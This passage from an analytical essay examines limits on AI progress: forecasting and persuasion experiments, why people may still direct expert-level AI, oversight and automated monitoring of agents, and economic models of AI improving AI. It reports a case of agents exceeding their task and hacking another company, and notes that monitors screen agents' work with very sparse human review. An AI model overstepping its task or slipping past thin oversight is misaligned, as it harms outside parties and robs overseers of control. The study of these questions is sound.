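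The evidence for a low ceiling comes from a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored, in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on American football and 6% less on box-office revenue. Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep matches even, which makes them unusually hard to predict. On Metaculus, Pro forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the corresponding gap in the sports data.

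Alexander estimates the highest score AI could reach on his scale by assuming that it will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance did:

- 56, if the gain matches that of prediction markets over simple statistical models.
- 65, if it matches the gain of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters.
- 85, if it matches the gain of chess programs over the best human players.

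None of these analogies measures how random politics is. Alexander puts about 70% on AI going far beyond the best humans. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that he trusts the trend too much. It also argues that, even if irreducible error does hold AI back, he gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit.

A small gain may still be valuable. Suppose a market gives an event a 50% chance, and the event is going to happen. Alexander calculates that an AI at his three limits would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. A well-calibrated forecaster could reach the 54% average by giving a 64% chance to half of the events that the market puts at 50%, and a 36% chance to the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% would come from the first half, so the average forecast for them would be 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Betting on these forecasts at even odds would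 make an average profit of 28% of the stake, before fees.

AI can change how organisations use forecasts without beating people, because it is much cheaper. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. When Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. But nobody will know for years how good AI is at such long-range questions, and the Metaculus Cup covers only four months.

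### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion must have a ceiling too, since some people won't change their minds whatever anyone writes to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people are close to this ceiling. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI model or a person who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

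All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and prizes of up to £1,000 gave them a reason to try hard. Many later returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

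| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (coaching experiment only) |
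| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters did slightly better after coaching, but the improvement could easily be due to chance. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI models. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

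AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

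This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider speed irrelevant to most work. They might reply that slow typing is a minor limitation, like limited patience, or that a team with prepared answers would do better. The experiment can't rule out the second possibility, because each person worked alone and could not paste text. But it does show that text can change people's opinions much more than skilled people manage when writing at normal speed.

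When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. AI still led by 1.5 points. That might matter in a close election if a campaign could hold millions of such conversations, but getting voters to chat for 14 minutes would be hard.

### Is giving to charity against one's self-interest?

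The first three experiments measured changes of opinion, which don't require people to give anything up, so they don't test the prediction about self-interest. The fourth comes closer, because participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (1,528 people) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1,019 people).

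Donors lost money, so they did act against their own interest in a narrow financial sense. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Their objection is stronger for £1. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, and someone who cares about children and donates after learning that the money helps them is acting on their own values. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people did with a new £1 bonus. Donors may have regretted the gift or just forgotten the conversation.

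The donation experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can outperform professional fundraisers in text, but weak evidence that it can talk people into harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have replied to it or to the forecasting results. In *At a glance*, they list their most important essays, and none of the titles refers to either. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said their general framework was still correct unless something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break.

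A better test would compare how well AI and professional fraudsters get people to hand over savings or passwords. No ethics committee would allow real losses, and if the researchers promised refunds, the participants would not really be acting against their own interests.

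## Would expert-level AI still need people to direct it?

If AI levels off at the level of a skilled accountant, engineer or lawyer, people might still have to direct it for any of four reasons: the AI may lack a skill that the job needs, people may have to say what they want, someone may have to check the work, and people may want to keep authority over some decisions however able the AI is. Only the lack of skill goes away automatically as AI improves, so whether AI will always need human direction depends on which reason is meant.

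### How each reason changes as AI improves

Expert-level AI has most of a professional's skills, but one missing skill can be enough to keep a person involved. If a job needs 20 skills and the AI has an independent 95% chance of having each one, it will have all 20 in only about 36% of such jobs. The missing skill may be mundane. For example, an AI that can't learn on the job needs a colleague who remembers what upset the client last year. Once developers fix that, the AI no longer needs the colleague for this task.

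In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much effort goes into describing the product unambiguously. A more able contractor needs less explanation, because it can guess most of the details and ask about the rest. But sometimes there is no answer to guess until someone makes a choice. If a town wants a better bus timetable, someone has to decide whether shorter waits on busy routes matter more than a service to outlying villages. A transport expert can work out what each option would cost but has no special right to choose between them. AI might predict the council's choice very accurately, but the prediction is useful only because the council has the right to decide. So people will always have to say what they want, though it may take very little of their time.

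Even if a system is reliable, people still have to check its work to know that it is. To be 95% confident that the system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one job in 1,000, a company has to check about 3,000 jobs and find no serious mistakes. When the company switches to a new model, it mostly has to start the count again.

The check can also be faulty. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests partly gave away the answer. A more capable model wouldn't have fixed this problem, because it would have used the same clue at least as well.

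Software can do the checking instead of a person. The program Lean can check a mathematical proof, and one AI system can review another's work. AI review is less useful if both systems miss the same errors, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved challenge.

Someone can have the right to make a decision without being the most skilled at it. A surgeon needs the patient's consent despite knowing far more medicine, and no improvement in surgery would change that. People could likewise insist that humans decide on prison sentences or the release of a powerful new AI model, even if AI would decide more skilfully. But this authority would mean little if people didn't understand what they were deciding. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of AI research themselves, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find problems. A board that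 gets all its information from AI can get a second opinion only from another AI.

### Specification and oversight as jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it to become a large part of human work. They point out that most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, whereas factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and do the tasks machines can't yet do. They expect AI to change office work in a similar way, with people working at the boundaries between AI systems. They also cite Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers. Drivers inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers, and she expects these parts of the job to be much harder to automate than motorway driving.

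This is a prediction about what share of human work will be oversight, and it gives little indication of how much human work will remain. If AI did everything in a firm except oversight, oversight would be 100% of the human work there, even if only two people did it.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action. They think this usually fails, either because the person becomes a rubber stamp or because a less safe competitor wins. They prefer methods that need human attention less often:

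- audits before a system goes into use and at intervals afterward
- monitoring that alerts a person when behaviour is unusual
- circuit breakers that stop the system at a preset limit
- permissions that cover only what the task requires
- actions that people can reverse

They think market forces will push companies towards such methods, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, and it has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes, which is plausible, but they compare only four companies, and the fate of the fourth, Tesla, is still undecided. Car crashes are also unusually visible, whereas a consulting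 firm and its clients may never find out that its AI gave slightly bad advice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail when companies can leave others to bear the harm from poor safety, and want regulation in those cases.

### Drexler's model of AI as services

How much people can direct AI also depends on how developers build it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services rather than a single agent with long-term goals of its own. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources, and then stop. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any single system improving itself.

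To plan a new school, for example, one service might draft several designs, another estimate their costs, and a third look for breaches of the fire code. People would choose a design, and none of the services would need a plan for the school's future or a stake in the choice. Each service could be far better than any human expert, so Drexler's model doesn't require AI to stop at expert level. People stay in charge in his model because they decide which services to use and what to do with the results.

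But every handover between services takes time and loses information. A system that keeps the whole project in memory will often do the job faster, and customers will pay for that. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of end-to-end automation an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the risks to deter companies from giving up too much control.

Bounded services can also combine into an unbounded system. A service that assigns tasks to other services, reads the results and assigns more tasks in effect manages them, and limits on the other services don't make it stop. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider people special because people use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. It argues that AI systems already use tools and could absorb other AI systems more literally than a person can.

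So far, developers have trained one general model instead of thousands of specialised services, but they often run many copies of it, each with a separate task. Drexler's services model is probably more useful as a design companies could choose than as a forecast of what they will choose.

### How long people were useful in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that had overtaken them. After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. In the first such match, in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the machine could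 matter more than skill at chess.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that human-computer chess teams beat the strongest computer playing alone, but the human had become useless by around 2013. That date is debatable, because the writer Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* (2016) that teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42 in a 2014 tournament, though these totals don't show how many games each side played. Either way, people seem to have remained useful for roughly 15 years after a computer beat the champion.

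The size of the machines' lead matters more than the number of years. In chess, people still added something when programs were about as good as the champion, and stopped only when the programs were far stronger. Expert-level AI is by definition not far stronger than the best professionals. So if other work resembles chess, a good professional working with such a system would keep beating the system alone for as long as AI stayed at that level.

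However, a person adds little to a machine that has the same weaknesses. Early chess programs calculated very well but planned badly, so a human planner helped a lot. Current models learned largely from human writing and may share more of our mistakes, which a human partner would be less likely to catch.

Chess also tests only whether human skill is still needed. The rules fix the goal, everyone can see who won, and nobody minds if a machine chooses the move. In a courtroom, people might still have to specify the goal, check the decision and authorise it, long after their involvement had stopped improving decisions.

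### Weak links

Even a small human part can determine how fast a whole job goes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours. AI speeds up 90 of those hours a hundredfold and does nothing for the other 10. The 90 hours shrink to 0.9, so the project now takes 10.9 hours and goes about nine times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s,

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

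Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 100 times | None |

In the 100-hour project, making the AI ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Giving the AI half of the remaining human work instead would raise the speed-up to nearly 17.

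Even these gains assume that people move to whichever step is causing the delay. A team of 90 programmers and 10 fully occupied reviewers would release no more software than before if the programmers became a hundred times faster but none of them switched to reviewing. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

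The economist Charles Jones applies the idea of weak links to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). If the economy needs many tasks that can't easily replace each other, huge improvements in some raise total output only modestly while the others lag behind. That limit disappears if machines can eventually do every task. But the weak link could be something other than human direction. A drug trial can take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients fare, and a faster scientist, human or artificial, can't shorten that wait.

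Weak links also limit how much direction people can give. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which people keep control of the direction while AI makes them far more productive. As The Decoder describes it, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if people spend at most 1% of the time the work used to take, which is less than five minutes for what was once an eight-hour day's work. A thousandfold gain would leave them about 29 seconds, enough time to choose a goal but not to check much.

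### Why companies may remove the reviewer

When human work is the slowest part of a job, companies gain the most by cutting it. Suppose the 10 human hours in the 100-hour project are all for checking. A company that skips the checking finishes each project in 0.9 hours, so it completes about 12 in the time a more careful rival takes to finish one.

Whether this pays depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose 1% of the AI's projects contain a serious mistake, checking would catch every mistake, there are customers for every project, and running the AI costs almost nothing. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake costs the company more than about 90 times what a good project earns. If only 0.1% of projects contain a serious mistake, the threshold rises to about 900 times what a good project earns. So Narayanan and Kapoor's market argument works well for aircraft design and rather badly for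 advertising copy. It also gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, unless the AI takes on work in which mistakes cost more.

More reliable AI also makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all mistakes and wrongly rejects 3% of good work. If 20 jobs in 1,000 contain a mistake, she rejects 10 bad jobs and about 29 good ones. If the AI improves until only 2 jobs in 1,000 contain a mistake, she rejects one bad job and about 30 good ones. After a few months of rejecting mostly good work, many reviewers would approve everything, and their managers might welcome it.

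The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals bought tools such as the sepsis predictor only after a long official process. But the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without going through their institutions. The study is good evidence that AI can spread quickly without official approval, but weaker evidence that people are giving up control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment.

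The two sides disagree less about AI near human level than about what comes later. The AI Futures Project accepts that control methods are important while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI remained unimpressive and did little on its own initiative. Expert-level AI that ran long projects by itself would be harder to control because, although it would be no smarter than the people overseeing it, it could produce far more work than they had time to read.

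### How much direction AI research still needs

In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks when people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

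OpenAI's researchers make heavy use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Because this figure counts only successes, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help.

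Researchers may have intervened for various reasons, such as spotting a bug that the agent missed or changing their minds about which experiment to run. Better models would reduce interventions that make up for the agent's lack of skill much more than those that tell it what the researcher wants. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This suggests that people do most of the planning, though the share would also be small because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

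OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human input (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI still intends people to supervise it, so they would hand over much of the work of specifying tasks but keep authority over the system.

Anthropic measures something slightly different, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one:

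| Rating | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly lead, and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and combine the parts |
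| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so people were still directing Claude closely for roughly two thirds of it. Even where Claude led, people supervised and approved the results. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a fully autonomous system would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

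The 26% is a rough figure. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic derived its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A change in how the raters judged probably can't fully explain an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months, but a similar figure from another company might mean something quite different.

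The scale also records only that a person is involved, not why. If a company required human approval for every change, no task could score above "leads", even if the approvers never found a mistake. An index that stayed at that level for years could mean the AI still lacked some skill, or the company had decided to keep authority for itself.

Tests of particular research tasks are better evidence of skill. In one test, CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data from a published paper and has to rerun the analysis and get the same results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

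Original research also requires someone to choose the question and judge whether the answer matters. Early signs suggest that AI can do some of this. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with its own research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

One accepted paper doesn't show how often such a system succeeds, and workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference. In everyday research at OpenAI, agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on the more complex tasks. AI can sometimes complete a research project alone, but researchers can't yet rely on it to do so.

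Human checking is already rare in at least one part of AI research. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, or records of agents' work, for further automated review, and about 50 reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore reviewed roughly one in every one or two million.

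These monitors check for dangerous behaviour, not weak research, which people may still catch when they read the results. The arrangement is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because it saves human attention for unusual cases, but it depends heavily on the monitors flagging the right ones. An AI system that still needs human direction also won't necessarily follow it. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their intended task and hacked into another company.

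## Under what conditions does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Good's case for an intelligence explosion leaves out the growing difficulty of each improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person could design an even better one, and that an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. But the second machine has a harder job than the first, because the first has already made the easiest improvements. If the difficulty of the remaining improvements grows faster than the machines' ability, each improvement takes longer than the last, even though every machine is better than its designer.

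Chalmers tried to fill this gap with his proportionality thesis, but he had little evidence for it. Economists have a more useful approach, an equation whose terms researchers can at least try to measure.

Some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for AI that has fully automated its own improvement. Others use it for any contribution by AI to the research that produces better AI, which already happens at OpenAI and Anthropic. People disagree about whether such contributions lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

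### An equation for the growth of ideas

Charles Jones, the economist who applied weak links to the whole economy, published an equation for technological progress in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and several other recent papers apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a given level of AI ability takes half as much computing power. |
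| dA/dt | How fast A is rising |
| L | The number of researchers |
| δ | How productive each researcher is |
| λ | How much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0 they don't get harder, and a higher value means that they get harder faster. |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold.

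Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. If λ and β are both 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, and a company has to double its research staff to restore the old pace. Something like this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where Chan and colleagues note that steady progress has required far more researchers over time. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can't be repeated, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing the size of a model against the amount of data (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

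The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### When AI systems are the researchers

Now suppose AI can do everything that human researchers do. The size of the workforce then depends on how many copies of the AI a company can run. With computing power C, and suitable units,

L = C × A.

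If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

and the growth rate becomes δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Higher efficiency now has two opposite effects. It enlarges the workforce, which speeds up research and contributes λ to the exponent. It also means the easier ideas have already been found, which slows research down and contributes −β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, AI systems still improve themselves, but more and more slowly.

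The following figures illustrate the equation and are not estimates from any of these papers. They assume fixed computing power, no crowding among researchers (λ = 1) and a first doubling of efficiency that takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
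| 0.7 | 35% longer | 6 months | About 7 years | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 6 months | About 3 weeks | 26 months |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient in all three cases. So a fairly small difference in r, which is hard to measure, determines whether this improvement comes gradually over a generation or causes an upheaval in two years.

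At r = 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that, after the tenth, infinitely many more would fit into the next three months. This is a finite-time singularity, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects one in reality. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

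The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly also depends on crowding. If r stays at 1.5 but λ is only 0.5, the ten doublings take 38 months instead of 26.

The step from A to the number of researchers also has a weakness. It works best if A means the efficiency of running AI, but existing estimates of r for AI use the efficiency of training it. More efficient training gives a company a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues get the same equation in that case only by assuming that the effective workforce grows in proportion to the efficiency gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

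### Tasks that only people can do

In the simple model, AI does all of the research from the start. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. He separates progress in capability, which increases the share of tasks AI can perform, from progress in efficiency, which increases how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

He finds that acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI workers must eventually wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't yet do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. The slower kind of progress eventually limits the acceleration, however fast the other kind is. His estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely to be the constraint.

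In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over all of the research, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a broader model. Progress could therefore accelerate even if a few research tasks still need people.

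How much those tasks hold research back depends on whether more of one kind of research can make up for less of another. Amdahl's law assumes it can't, so research gets at most 10 times faster if people still do 10% of the work. Tadepalli's formula allows some substitution, which he measures on a scale where 0 means none. If people still do 10% of the work, the limit is about 370 times with his value of 0.61 and about 27 times with a value of 0.3. Chan and colleagues say data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much they will constrain progress, so it is hard to know which limit is closest to the truth.

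Benjamin Jones (2025), another economist, applies much the same reasoning to research in general, from cancer drugs to software design. AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. AI research could therefore accelerate a great deal even if drug research, which has to wait for trials in patients, does not.

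### Experiments and data

AI researchers mostly test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%.

Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of a company's chips for a day. The company can run 100 experiments a day, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. Adding researchers would help very little, though better ones would choose better experiments. The equation L = C × A omits this limit on experiments, because computing power enters it only as a way to run researchers.

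Greater efficiency may not remove the limit. If efficiency doubles, last year's experiment needs half the computing power, but the company's next full-sized model also matches one that would previously have needed twice the computing power. If experiments must grow in step with the models they are meant to improve, the company can still run only 100 a day. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion in that case.

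It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might get better at this. But the benefits of some discoveries hardly show up in small tests. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, improves performance greatly with a lot of computing power but only slightly with a little.

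The transformer also shows why past progress may be a poor guide to progress with fixed computing power. If many algorithmic improvements helped only because companies kept buying chips, some of the gains attributed to algorithms came from the chips, and estimates of r from that period are too high. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they outgrow the available computing power. But they also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for different kinds of algorithms.

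A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues quote one researcher's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers can gain only once from filtering bad text out of the training data, for example. Other researchers think most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less. AI research is relatively protected from a shortage, because AI systems can test changes to a model and learn from the results.

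### The time needed to train a model

A better way to train models from scratch doesn't speed up research until a company has used it to train a model, and large training runs can take three months or more. The equation, however, assumes that every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, so in the example with r = 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about three weeks.

Developers can work around this by improving an existing model with extra training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten each training run. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much these methods can help.

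Ord argues that this delay matters more than most of the literature has recognised. He combines the exponents of the earlier equation into a single one, 1 + λ − β. He writes it as r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research effort, so p is a safer name:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k covers everything else. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. With no crowding, r = 1.5 corresponds to p = 1.33, and r = 0.7 to p = 0.57.

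In this equation, any growth that is faster than exponential ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord shows that this is partly because the equation uses a power of A. The equation might instead be dA/dt = A × log A, perhaps because each AI researcher gets slightly more productive as the number of colleagues rises. If A then starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite. Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this, and Ord would have considered them a minor exception if not for the delay in the loop.

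He calls that delay the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once around the loop from better AI to better AI research to the next AI. If the generation time is always three months, the loop runs four times a year. Even if each run multiplies AI's abilities by a million, four finite steps cannot add up to infinity. A singularity requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly enough. The improvement per step doesn't have to grow, as long as it doesn't shrink so fast that the total levels off.

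Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about the subject in 1985. Suppose AIs design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. By the end of the fourth year, computers would be infinitely fast.

But if factories need at least three months to produce each generation, speed doubles only five times by the end of the fourth year. After that it doubles four times a year, which makes computers 16 times faster every year. There is no longer a singularity, but this would still be far faster than any progress in the history of computing.

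Ord thinks every real loop has such a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but will probably soon run out of improvements to make. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to put to use, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would speed up as AI replaced work done at human speed, then settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit.

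This makes it hard to recognise an explosion from a few months of data. If AI's abilities grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be faster than exponential but not necessarily heading for a singularity. A measurement over a short period also cannot prove that an acceleration will continue, since the relationship may change later. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would be a sensible addition to estimates of r.

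His result is less reassuring than it may sound because, as he points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. All of these equations stop being realistic well before they reach infinity, so the minimum generation time probably matters more in practice than whether a singularity is mathematically possible.

### More researchers or better ones?

When A measures the efficiency of running AI, the equation describes how many AI researchers a company can run, not how clever they are. Ord therefore calls the outcome an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. A company could go from a million expert-level AI researchers to a billion without any of them becoming smarter, so this kind of acceleration is possible even if AI levels off at expert ability.

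Ord suggests treating the equation as something like a lower bound. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their time.

But the equation may also exaggerate the value of having more researchers. Tadepalli objects that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues make a similar point but conclude that if no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, a gain in ability is worth more than the equation allows. Both points can be right, in which case the equation would overestimate an acceleration that came only from running more copies of an AI, and underestimate one that also came from making each copy better.

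Choosing a different measure of progress doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and eventually to zero. The average time between its mistakes then becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. Ord says the time horizons published by METR, a group that tests AI systems, have the same weakness. An AI with an infinite time horizon could finish tasks like those in METR's test however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

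### Acceleration in AI research alone

Better algorithms may improve AI at some kinds of work much more than at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities affect whether AI's improvement of AI accelerates, so AI research could still speed up even if AI were very bad at negotiation, nursing or running a company.

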